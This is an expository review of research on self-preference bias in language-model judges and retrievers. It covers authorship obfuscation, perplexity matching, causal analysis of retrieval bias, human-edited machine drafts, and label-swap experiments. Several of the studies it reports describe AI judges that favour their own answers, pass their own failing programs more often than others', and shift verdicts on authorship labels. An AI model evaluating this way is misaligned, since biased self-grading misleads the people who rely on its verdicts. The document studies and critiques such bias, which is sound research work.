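Xu and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to tell the judges to focus on the résumé's content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written it. This reduced Llama's gap from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61% and DeepSeek's from 72% to 60%. They took this as a sign that the judges had been recognizing their own writing. But they didn't test recognition, and telling a judge to focus on content could also make it less sensitive to polish.

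The other remedy was a majority vote among the judge and two small models that have almost no preference. This reduced GPT-4o's gap to 30%, Llama's to 23% and DeepSeek's to 29%. Most of that reduction would occur even if the two small models voted at random. They would agree half the time, settling the result without bias, and split the other half, leaving the judge's vote to decide. This would halve any gap, taking GPT-4o's from 82% to 41%, but it would also discard half of whatever good judgment the judge had.

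### Disguising a judge's own answer

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide a judge's own writing from it. Panickssery and colleagues had hypothesized that judges favor their own texts partly because they recognize them, and had tested this by fine-tuning models. If the hypothesis is right, disguising the texts should reduce the preference.

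The texts were answers to questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and four options per question. Five models answered each question by choosing an option and giving a short reason. The same models then judged pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer and dropped any verdict that changed with the order. They focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right. A judge that picks its own answer here shows harmful self-preference.

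In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Over about 6,700 harmful cases, the correlation between claiming the wrong answer and voting for it was 0.63, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits the hypothesis, but the correlation would also arise if both responses had a common cause. A judge that still judges the wrong option correct may vote for it for that reason, and claim it because it matches the answer the judge would have given.

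Editing the text is a stronger test than measuring a correlation. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's reason for its answer with synonyms, avoiding very common words and words from the question. The edit did not change the chosen option, so wrong answers stayed wrong. Afterward, the judges generally recognized their own answers less often and chose the competitor's correct answer more often. Mahbub and Feng then repeated the test with four more judges.

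| Judge | Chose the correct answer in harmful cases, before and after the edit | Recognized its own answer, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8%, 33.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8%, 32.2% | 67.0%, 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3%, 31.4% | 76.2%, 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6%, 63.9% | 46.2%, 42.8% |

All four models improved, though three still chose the wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Larger improvements did not correspond to larger losses of recognition. Mistral improved the most, but it had hardly ever identified its own answers, so the synonyms could remove little recognition.

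### Did the synonyms make the answers worse?

An awkward synonym could make an answer worse, and judges might reject it for that reason alone. To check, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, since a drop in quality should make these judges less likely to choose the edited answers too. These judges' choices changed much less than those of judges evaluating their own work. Thirty people also compared 500 answers before and after the edit, with five people per answer, and showed no significant preference for either version.

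These checks make a large loss of quality unlikely, but they don't prove that recognition was the cause. A model's own text is predictable to it, so a synonym that someone else picks will usually be less predictable to that model than to another. A judge that favored predictable text would therefore react most strongly to edits of its own answers, even if it didn't recognize them as its own.

When Mahbub and Feng applied the edits to correct answers as well, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 percentage points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the original judges. DeepSeek-V3 had become more accurate on the harmful cases, so the edits must have reduced its support for its own correct answers as well as its incorrect ones.

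Computer programs allow a stricter check on content, because a researcher can run them. Mahbub and Feng took solutions to short programming tasks by two Llama models and had another model restyle them. They kept only the restyled programs whose output matched the original's on every test, which excluded 2%. Llama 3.3 70B then picked GPT-4o's correct program over its own faulty one 50% of the time, up from 39%. Against GPT-3.5's programs, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, although its recognition of its own code did not fall. Llama 3.1 70B improved against only three of its six competitors. Matching output shows that a program still does the same thing, but restyling may have changed how clear the code is, which may also affect a judge's choice.

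### When the judge paraphrases its competitor

Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges then recognized their own answers more often than before, and harmful self-preference increased. The researchers had expected removing the whole difference in style to reduce self-preference more than substituting two synonyms does.

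Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that style had been hiding the effect of what they call shared belief, where a judge favors an answer because it agrees with it. When both answers are in the same style, they differ mainly in what they claim. A judge can still often guess correctly which answer it wrote by checking which one it would choose now, and it can vote for that answer for the same reason.

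A more mundane possibility is that the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer badly, because it had to restate an argument for an option it had rejected. The human comparison that found no loss of quality covered only the synonym edits, and the risk of such a loss is much greater when a whole answer is paraphrased.

A judge that favors an answer because it shares the belief behind it would favor the same answer from anyone, so this also isn't self-preference in the sense of favoring a text for being one's own. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used, which replaces the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer, would show how much of the preference remains after accounting for agreement. Combining it with the paraphrase would hold both style and belief fixed.

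### Swapping the answer and the reasoning

Mahbub and Feng set style against belief to see which has more influence on the judge. Suppose the judge originally chose option B, which is wrong, and its competitor chose option C, which is right. In the swapped version, the competitor writes the reasoning for B, and the judge's model writes the reasoning for C. The judge will pick B if it follows its earlier belief and C if it favors its own style.

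After the swap, the three larger models chose C more often than before, while the two smaller models stuck to B more often. So the larger models, which had shown the most harmful self-preference, often gave up their own answer when the argument for the alternative was in their own words.

This result can be reconciled with the paraphrase experiment, where belief prevailed, if both factors matter and familiar prose has the stronger effect on large models. Prose can then outweigh belief when the answers differ in style, but after a paraphrase makes the prose alike, belief is the only one of the two factors that still distinguishes them. Mahbub and Feng conclude that recognition and self-preference can operate at several levels, from word choice to opinion. They consider complete removal implausible because a judge would have to ignore its own beliefs about what is correct.

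The swap has a weakness too, because it changes the quality of the arguments. The judge's model now argues for the correct option, which the passage supports, while the competitor has to defend a wrong one. Large models also tend to argue better than small ones. A fair judge might therefore switch to C because the case for C had become more convincing. Outside judges could help test this, as they did with the synonyms. If they switched to C just as often, the quality of the arguments would be enough to explain the judge's switches.

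### Machine drafts with human editors

In a third approach, a person edits a machine draft. The edited text has machine content and partly human wording, a combination absent from plain comparisons of human and machine texts. Several research teams have built collections of such texts, mostly for purposes other than testing judges.

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 trained creative writers edited 1,057 paragraphs that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had written in response to questions derived from published fiction and essays. The writers made 8,035 edits, about three quarters of which replaced one phrase with another. They mostly corrected awkward wording, poor sentence structure, needless explanation and clichés.

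Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing how they differed: the raw machine draft, a writer's edit and an edit by the model that had produced the draft. No one ranked a paragraph they had seen before. In 600 rankings, the writer's edit came first 65% of the time. The average ranks were about 1.5 for the writer's edit, 2.0 for the model's edit and 2.5 for the raw draft.

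This ranking is direct evidence that rewriting changes quality. Professional writers judged the model's drafts better even after the model's own edits, so a judge that preferred the edited version to the raw one would be agreeing with experts. The human edits also changed more than style. About 30% of those other than deletions changed the meaning, by an automatic measure of similarity. For example, one writer replaced a vague remark about unsaid words with the fact that a character had not told her family that her boyfriend was black. Xu and colleagues mention a related experiment on résumés by Wiles and colleagues, in which algorithmic writing help improved applicants' writing and led to more hires.

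*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) is a larger collection for testing programs that detect machine text. For each of its 2,187 prompts, it has a human response, a raw response by one of ten models, an expert's edit of that response and six edits by other models. The experts corrected facts as well as style, so quality changed here too. The guidelines suggested changing 20% to 40% of a text, but the experts changed about 70% on average.

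Detector scores indicate how much of the machine's trace each kind of editing removes. The usual score is the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector called Binoculars scored 84% on raw machine texts and 61% on texts that experts had edited. It scored 80% on texts edited by Llama 3.1 70B and 78% on those edited by GPT-4o, even though the prompts had asked these models to make the text more natural or human-like. Texts edited by a model thus remain recognizable as machine-made, perhaps because the model adds traces of its own. Expert editing doesn't remove every trace either, since the detector that did best on raw texts still scored 78% afterward.

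Ordinary users remove less of a draft's machine style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited machine drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, and wrote others without help. The researchers measured stylistic similarity with a model trained to tell authors apart. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style by about half a standard deviation, but they remained closer to machine writing than to the person's unassisted writing, by 1.4 standard deviations. The participants considered the edited drafts to be as representative of their style as their unassisted writing. Experimenters therefore can't rely on the editors to decide when a draft has become human in style.

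### How model judges treat edited drafts

One experiment has shown such texts to model judges, although it was designed to measure how well they judge writing quality. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 201 sets of texts from their earlier collection, each with a raw draft, a model's edit and a writer's edit. The judges compared every pair within a set, in both orders. Each judge's score was how often it agreed with the majority of three professional writers, so guessing would give 50%.

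The judges agreed with the writers less often than guessing would: GPT-4o 37.8% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 39.2%, o1 39.8% and o3 41.4%. A judge that couldn't distinguish the texts would score near 50%, so these judges must have detected a difference and preferred the texts the writers liked less. Since the writers usually ranked the human edit first, the judges most likely favored the versions with less human editing.

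The scores don't prove this, because they combine three kinds of pairs. Two thirds of the pairs include a human edit, and the rest compare a raw draft with a model's edit. If GPT-4o agreed with the writers on half of the pairs without a human edit, it agreed with them on about 32% of the others, which would be a clear preference against human editing. But if it disagreed with the writers on every pair without a human edit, it could have agreed with them on as many as 57% of the others, and it would have no such preference. The first case is much more plausible, and separate scores for each kind of pair would show which is correct. The scores also combine drafts by the judge's own model with drafts by others, so they can't isolate self-preference.

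A model could learn to use the information that the writers relied on. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a much smaller model on pairs of raw and edited paragraphs, and it agreed with the writers on up to 76% of these comparisons. Giving GPT-4o five examples in the prompt raised its score only from 37.8% to 40.3%.

The same benchmark compares published human prose with machine versions of it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given summaries of 280 passages by award-winning authors and told to write paragraphs from them in each author's style. As judges, GPT-4o chose the human original in only 7.5% of pairs and o1 in 25.8%, but o3 chose it in 67.7%. Even so, o3's choices between edited drafts still tended to differ from the writers' choices. Famous passages may be a poor test of human style because they may have been in a judge's training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues also assumed that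 the original was better in these pairs and did not collect a ranking.

### Separating the editor from the author

A clearer test would compare four responses to the same prompt: a model's raw output, a human's edit of it, a model's edit of it, and a response written by a human. The sets of three in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* lack the human-written response. Beemo has all four, so a researcher could show them to a judge without commissioning new writing.

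| Comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|
| Raw output and model's edit | A further round of machine revision |
| Raw output and human edit | Human revision of the same draft |
| Human edit and model's edit | Who revised the draft |
| Human edit and human original | Who wrote the first draft |

If judges respond mainly to surface style, they should prefer the model's edit to the human edit and have little preference between the human edit and the human original. If they respond to something that survives editing, such as which points a machine includes and in what order, they should prefer the human edit to the human original, even though people worked on the wording of both. If they respond to quality, their choices should follow human readers' ratings in every comparison.

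Beemo's human originals average 153 tokens, the raw outputs 216, the human edits 184 and the model edits about 100. A judge that favored longer answers could therefore produce several of the predicted patterns through length alone. To use these texts, the researcher would have to select pairs of similar length, show each pair in both orders, and use a judge that had neither written nor edited the texts. Adding a judge that had written or edited them would then measure self-preference separately.

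Two more versions would complete the design: a human original edited by a model and one edited by another person. Xu and colleagues' revised résumés are an example of the first. The second is just as important, because any revision may improve a text. If judges preferred the person's revision as strongly as the model's, the advantage would come from revision rather than machine style. The human readers who rate quality should see exactly what the judge sees and answer the same question, unlike the raters in the résumé experiment.

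## Comparing texts that a model finds equally predictable

A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text, so a judge that rewards predictable wording will tend to favor its own writing even without recognizing it. It will favor anyone else's text just as much when that text is equally predictable.

Favoritism in newer models still needs an explanation of this kind. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions and placed their own an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the difference.

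The predictability hypothesis can be tested because it implies that when a judge finds two texts equally predictable, having written one of them doesn't affect which it prefers.

### How the comparison works

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested the hypothesis on pairs of chatbot answers. They computed the perplexity of both answers under the judge, given the user's question, and sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. In each bin, they calculated how often the judge chose answer A, separately for pairs in which A was the judge's own answer and pairs in which neither answer was the judge's.

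Some invented numbers show what this can reveal. A judge compares 100 pairs of each kind:

| Predictability of A compared with B | A's win rate | Pairs where A is the judge's own | Pairs without the judge's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much higher | 80% | 70 | 25 |
| About equal | 50% | 20 | 50 |
| Much lower | 20% | 10 | 25 |

The judge's own answers win 68 of their 100 comparisons, while answer A wins 50 of the 100 comparisons between other models. Within each row, the win rate is the same for both kinds of pairs, so the 18-point gap that looks like self-preference arises entirely because the judge's own answers are mostly in the top row.

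Now suppose the judge also favored its own answers for some other reason, which raised their win rates to 90%, 60% and 30%. They would win 78 comparisons overall, and a 10-point gap would remain in every row. Predictability could not explain that gap if the bins were narrow enough. In a wide bin, the judge's own answers may still be more predictable than the others, which could explain some of the gap.

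### The original result

The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Wataoka and colleagues used a collection of 33,000 such conversations and had eight models judge the same pairs in both orders. They measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge agreed with voters who preferred its answer, minus the rate at which it agreed with voters who preferred the other one. GPT-4 had the largest gap, 52 percentage points, agreeing with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes against them.

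A fair judge could also have a large gap on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. They will vote for GPT-4 in 820 pairs and against it in 180, but half of the 180 votes against it will be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and only 50% of the votes against it, a gap of 49 points without any bias. Voters in the real data preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so much of its 52-point gap may have arisen in this way. The same effect makes a weak model look biased against itself.

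Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so their perplexity test covered only six small open models. Four of these (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Koala 13B and OASST-Pythia 12B) clearly favored the more predictable answer, and more strongly than the human voters did. Their win rates within each bin were also similar whether or not the pair included their own text. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, did not fit this pattern. For all six models, their own answers were more predictable on average than other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that "the essence of the bias lies in perplexity".

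For the four models that fit, this is good evidence that authorship adds little once predictability is equal. It is weaker evidence that the preference for predictable text is a bias. Predictable answers may be better on average, and a judge that detects quality more consistently than casual voters would then favor them more strongly than those voters do. OASST-Pythia favored predictable text, and its own text was predictable to it, yet its measured self-preference was slightly negative. The flaw in the measure might explain this, since it lowers weak models' scores.

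Wataoka and colleagues later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favored predictable answers more than the voters did. But the collection contained no answers by these models, so the researchers could not use them to test whether predictability accounts for self-preference. The collection also contained no human answers, so none of these results directly measures a preference for machine text over human text.

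### A causal estimate from search systems

Several earlier studies of search systems found that dense retrievers rank a machine's rewrite of a document above the human original, even when the meaning is nearly the same. A dense retriever is a language model that converts a query and a document into lists of numbers and calculates a relevance score from them. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, attribute the higher ranking to the rewrite's lower perplexity, meaning that its text is more predictable to a language model.

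They first varied perplexity by having Llama 2 rewrite human documents at six settings of its temperature, which controls how much randomness enters its choice of words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable rewrites, and these got higher relevance scores. In each of three collections, the correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8. To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, three people compared 20 rewrites per setting and collection with the originals, and nearly always found them equally relevant to the query. However, the correlations are between averages, which can correlate strongly even if perplexity predicts the scores of individual documents poorly.

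Wang and colleagues then drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A document's perplexity depends on its source (human or machine) and on its meaning, since casual conversation is easier to predict than a research paper. The meanings of the document and the query determine the true relevance. The retriever's score should depend only on true relevance, but it also depends on perplexity. Because meaning affects both perplexity and relevance, a plain correlation between perplexity and score could mislead.

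To get around this, they used an instrument, which is a variable that changes the suspected cause and has no other way of affecting the outcome. Their instrument is the document's source, *S*, which is 1 for a machine rewrite and 0 for a human original. The estimate takes two regressions:

$$\hat{P} = \beta_1 S \qquad\qquad \hat{R} = \beta_2 \hat{P} + \text{remainder}$$

The first regression predicts perplexity *P* from the source alone. The second relates the retriever's score *R* to this predicted perplexity, which varies only with the source, not with meaning. A negative *β*₂ means lower perplexity raises the score.

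Because the source has only two values, the procedure amounts to a division:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\text{average score of rewrites} - \text{average score of originals}}{\text{average perplexity of rewrites} - \text{average perplexity of originals}}$$

If rewriting raises the score by 0.2 and lowers perplexity by 0.4, the estimate is −0.5. The formula would give the same estimate if the retriever ignored perplexity and rewarded rewrites for being clearer. The calculation therefore measures how much the retriever favors rewrites, and the claim that perplexity causes this preference comes from the assumptions.

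Wang and colleagues state three assumptions. The first is that a text's source affects its perplexity, which is easy to confirm. The second is that source is independent of meaning, which they defend by arguing that a model can rewrite a document on any subject. The third is that source affects the score only through perplexity. This is doubtful because rewriting also changes vocabulary, sentence structure and length, and they themselves write that rewrites may be more coherent and easier to read.

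The method gave 18 estimates of perplexity's effect, one for each of six retrievers on each of three collections. Ten were statistically significant, all negative. Five of the ten came from one collection, and only one came from SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. On TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection, the estimates for RoBERTa and ANCE were positive but not significant. Yet both retrievers ranked machine rewrites well above human originals there, so the estimated effect of perplexity can't explain those rankings.

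Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by subtracting *β*₂ times a document's perplexity from its score. This moved the rankings toward human text in all 18 cases, sometimes too far. On one collection, ANCE went from clearly favoring machine text to favoring human text even more strongly. The correction may be useful, but it doesn't show that perplexity caused the bias, because subtracting points for any feature more common in machine text would have had a similar effect.

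Their explanation of why retrievers would respond to perplexity starts from how developers build them. Most begin as models that learn to fill in missing words, and then undergo fine-tuning, or further training, to match queries with documents. Wang and colleagues prove that under certain simplifications

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_2}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_1}{\partial d}$$

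Here *d* is the retriever's numerical representation of a document, *L*₁ is the error in predicting the document's words, and *L*₂ is the negative of the relevance score. The entries of *K* are positive, and the circled dot means entry-by-entry multiplication. Therefore, any small change to a single entry of *d* that makes the words easier to predict also raises the relevance score. The proof assumes, among other things, that fine-tuning preserves the link between the representation and the words it encodes.

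### Retraining the judge on the same texts

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, kept the texts fixed and compared retrievers before and after fine-tuning. The texts were human passages from two collections, SciFact and NQ320K, and Llama 2 rewrites of those passages. The bias score is the difference in ranking quality between the human and machine versions, as a percentage of the average of the two. Positive scores mean the retriever favors human text.

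Before fine-tuning, a retriever called Contriever favored human text, scoring +19.9 on the SciFact passages and +17.7 on those from NQ320K. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a large general collection that developers commonly use for this purpose, it favored machine text, scoring −25.5 and −22.6. The passages had not changed, so neither had their perplexity under any outside model. This reversal is a problem for Wang and colleagues' account, which used perplexities from BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model, for every retriever.

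After MS MARCO training, preferences shifted toward machine text in only five of Xion and Nejdl's eight combinations of retriever and collection, although they describe the shift as consistent. The other three had started with an extreme preference for machine text, which training reduced. In one of these, the score went from −95.6 to +7.4, which favors human text. The other seven combinations all favored machine text after training.

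A more direct comparison varied only the wording of the training passages. In all eight combinations, retrievers scored lower after training on machine rewrites than after training on the human originals. Contriever's score on NQ320K, for example, was +96.4 after training on the originals and −49.7 after training on the rewrites. The retrievers evidently learned to favor the kind of prose they had seen paired with queries.

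Fine-tuning could also have changed which passages are predictable to a retriever. To check, Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each fine-tuned retriever and computed perplexity from the retriever's representations. They then counted how often the more predictable version of a passage got the higher relevance score. Guessing would give 50%. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2% before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterward, and the other results were also near or below 50%.

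The 46.1% agreement is the more informative result because, after that training, Contriever favored machine text but did not tend to favor the passages it found more predictable. However, the word-predicting layer was built for the original BERT and may measure predictability poorly when it receives a fine-tuned model's representations. Such errors would pull the agreement toward 50% even if predictability mattered. Together, the two sets of experiments make it likely that training data determine which source a retriever favors and that perplexity is at most one of several cues.

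### Self-preference among predictable outputs

Retrievers don't write, so they can't show self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the predictability hypothesis on judges that do. Their judges see one output at a time and decide whether it meets a specific requirement. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the requirement is to pass a particular test. On IFEval it is an instruction such as to use no commas. A computer can check both, so Pombal and colleagues could restrict their measure to requirements that the output really failed:

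$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Qwen 3 4B, for instance, wrongly passed 28.8% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench and an average of 13.0% of other models' failures, for a ratio of 2.21.

For nine judges with public weights, Pombal and colleagues sorted all the outputs by their perplexity under each judge and divided them into quarters. If predictability explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 within each quarter. In the most predictable quarter, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective requirements, and 0.94 on IFEval. The other quarters are of little use because they contained few of the judges' own outputs, and one had a ratio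 of 17.63 with an interval from 0 to 44.

The evidence against the hypothesis comes mainly from programming. HealthBench's ratio of 1.03 is statistically distinguishable from 1 but small, and its reference verdicts were majority votes of five models rather than facts a computer could check. Even the 1.48 might be partly due to predictability, because each bin held a quarter of all outputs, and outputs in the same bin could still differ in predictability. Length may also be a factor, since across all twelve judges in the study, the LiveCodeBench ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest.

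Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine judges whether they had written each output, then calculated separate ratios for the judges' own outputs that they identified as theirs and those that they didn't.

| Benchmark | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs it did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, judges were stricter with their own programs than with others' when they failed to recognize them, with a ratio of 0.72. If failing to recognize a program only removed favoritism, the ratio should be near 1. One explanation is that judges claim programs that look correct to them and deny writing those that look faulty. Apparent correctness would then cause both the claim and the lenient verdict, so the result may be weaker evidence than it looks that recognition causes favoritism. Predictability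 could also be a common cause, if judges claim whatever they find familiar. Pombal and colleagues split the outputs by perplexity and by recognition separately, so their results can't show whether recognition matters among equally predictable outputs.

### Preferences that predictability leaves unexplained

Predictability might explain other preferences that judges have, and researchers have tested one of them in a similar way. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judges a right and a wrong answer to the same question, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favored the English answer, although the prompt told them to ignore language. Judges might favor the English answer simply because it is more predictable, since models have seen far more English than, say, Yoruba.

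Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference. A correlation of that size accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. They then fitted

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\text{ppl} + \sum_n \gamma_n\,[\,l=n\,]$$

where *y* is the strength of the preference for one answer, Δppl is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities, and each *γ* is an extra effect for one language pair. If only predictability mattered, adding the *γ* terms would not improve the fit. It did improve it, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, and less for Chinese. The same pattern is visible without the regression. At an equal difference in perplexity, a judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

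The perplexity measurements are rough. A short test answer can have high perplexity just because the model would have phrased it differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 reword each answer in the judge's own style and measured the perplexity of the reworded version. They acknowledge that the remaining noise may exaggerate the role of language. A regression that controls for a noisy measure of predictability removes only part of predictability's influence, and the rest can show up as an effect of language. Any preference that remains after matching, including the 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, can likewise partly reflect predictability.

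Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, used overlap with human writing in place of perplexity. They had nine judge models, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, compare human and machine summaries of the same articles. They used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words, asked the summarizing models for about 100 words, and scored each machine summary by how many words and short phrases it shared with the human one. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55 out of 1, so the researchers added higher-scoring ones by asking models to rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. They counted a judge's choice only if it stayed the same when the two summaries were swapped.

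For eight of the nine judges, the preference for machine summaries grew as the overlap fell. When the overlap was high, judges mostly chose by position, as one would expect when two texts are nearly identical. Surprisingly, they rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. Fang and colleagues suggest that machine texts share some stylistic marker, but a summary with low overlap may also include different facts, and the study has no human ratings of which summaries were better. Overlap with one person's summary is also a poor measure of human style, since another person's summary might score just as low.

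### What matching on perplexity cannot do

Two texts that match in perplexity for one judge may not match for another, so a researcher who wants several judges to compare the same pairs generally can't match those pairs for all of them. Researchers may not be able to get perplexities for closed models at all. The perplexity analysis did not include GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference in Wataoka and colleagues' study, or GPT-5, which had by far the largest on LiveCodeBench, with a ratio of 20.

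Authorship and style also affect a text's perplexity, which may in turn influence the judge's verdict. Comparing only equally predictable texts removes this effect from the measurement, so a preference can disappear from every bin and still operate in practice. If a judge chose GPT-4's product listings only because they were predictable, matching would reduce the measured preference to zero, but sellers who write their own listings would still lose just as many customers. A result like that of Wataoka and colleagues therefore may explain how self-preference arises, but it does not show that self-preference is absent.

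Matching human with machine texts creates a further problem because machine texts are usually more predictable. The matched pairs will combine unusually predictable human texts, such as formulaic notices or famous passages from the training data, with unusually surprising machine texts, perhaps surprising because they contain mistakes. Matching can therefore introduce differences in quality that the full collection didn't have. It may also leave few pairs to compare, as happened in Pombal and colleagues' upper quarters, where even the comparison among machine texts failed. This is a version of the limit that Neubrander and colleagues proved for detailed descriptions of texts.

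Equal perplexity doesn't mean equal style, either. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. It is also 4 if the model gives half the tokens a probability of one and the rest a probability of one in sixteen. The first text is mildly surprising throughout, while the second mixes predictable tokens with very surprising ones, so a judge could easily prefer one of them. No measure of a text's wording can explain a label effect, because the text is identical in both conditions.

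### Writing texts to a target perplexity

Most of these studies measured the perplexity of existing texts, then sorted the texts by it or adjusted for it, so predictable texts may also differ from less predictable ones in subject, length or quality. An experimenter could avoid some of these differences by writing versions of the same text at perplexity levels chosen in advance.

Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment is the closest to this, because it deliberately changed perplexity while keeping the underlying document the same. But temperature only shifts average perplexity, so individual rewrites did not have to reach a particular value. All the rewrites were also machine-written, and the scores came from retrievers, which estimate relevance and not quality. No judge in these studies was shown human and machine texts written to a preset perplexity.

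Such an experiment might start with a human and a machine description of the same product. People would write many paraphrases of the human text, and a model would write many of the machine text. The researcher would compute each version's perplexity under the judge, then keep one human and one machine version with a perplexity of 8 and one of each with a perplexity of 16. If only predictability matters, the judge should prefer the versions at 8 to those at 16, whoever wrote them, and should choose human and machine versions equally often when their perplexity is the same. Human raters would have to confirm that the versions were equally good, since making a text more surprising can easily make it worse.

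A second judge would make the test more informative. Some of the texts would be more predictable to one judge than to the other. If each judge favored the texts that were more predictable to it, neither quality nor a general preference for machine prose would easily explain the difference, because both judges would be reading the same texts.

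## Showing true, false or no authorship labels

Researchers can change only the authorship labels, without rewriting or matching the texts. They usually show the judge the same two texts in three conditions: with no labels, with true labels and with swapped labels. Panickssery and colleagues swapped labels in one part of their 2024 work, and others have since designed whole experiments around swapping them.

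### Queneau against GPT-4

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, applied the three conditions to Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* (1947), a French literary classic that tells one trivial story ninety-nine times, each time in a different style. A man quarrels with another passenger on a crowded bus, and two hours later a friend advises him to add a button to his overcoat. Haverals and Martin took thirty of these exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney dialect and one that avoids the letter "e". To produce a machine counterpart to each exercise, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story with a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

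The judge had to pick the version that better matched the named style. One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Thirteen models judged every pair three times in each condition. GPT-4 was not among them, so no model judged its own output. The 556 human participants each made five comparisons in only one condition, so they could not notice the swap.

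The table shows how often judges chose the machine version, including in three variants of the experiment with other labels or judges. The last column is the swapped-label figure minus the true-label figure.

| Judges and labels | Blind | True | Swapped | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
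| Models, "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| 14 models judging texts by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

With the original labels, the models' label effect was two and a half times as large as the human one, and each of the thirteen models had a larger effect than the human average. However, the 34.3 points combine two changes, because swapping the labels relabels GPT-4's text from "AI" to "human" and Queneau's from "human" to "AI". Adding one label to one text could have a much smaller effect.

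The even split in the blind condition averages out strong preferences on individual exercises. Without labels, the models never chose GPT-4's version of "Hesitation" but chose its version of "Logical analysis" 95% of the time. Swapping the labels had no effect on the choice for "Hesitation" and shifted it by 18 points for "Logical analysis". For "Cockney", where the blind vote was closer, at 59%, the swap shifted the choice by 67 points. The average label effect therefore depends partly on how many exercises with close blind votes the experiment includes.

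Labels affected the models' choices even when the style had a checkable rule. GPT-4's attempt to avoid the letter "e" uses it nine times, while Wright's translation never does. The models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time with true labels and 63.9% with swapped ones. People's choices shifted in the opposite direction, from 38.7% to 18.2%, though each of those figures comes from only about thirty participants.

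### How much the wording adds

The original labels do more than distinguish a person from a machine, because one names a celebrated writer and the other names a commercial product. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the model experiment with a label favorable to the AI and with a neutral pair. The neutral labels reduced the effect from 34.3 points to 23.1, or by about a third. Haverals and Martin describe the effects of the different labels as comparable in size and conclude that the specific wording doesn't matter, but a good part of the original effect came from the names and phrasing. The remaining effect is still large, so the words "AI" and "human" evidently matter on their own.

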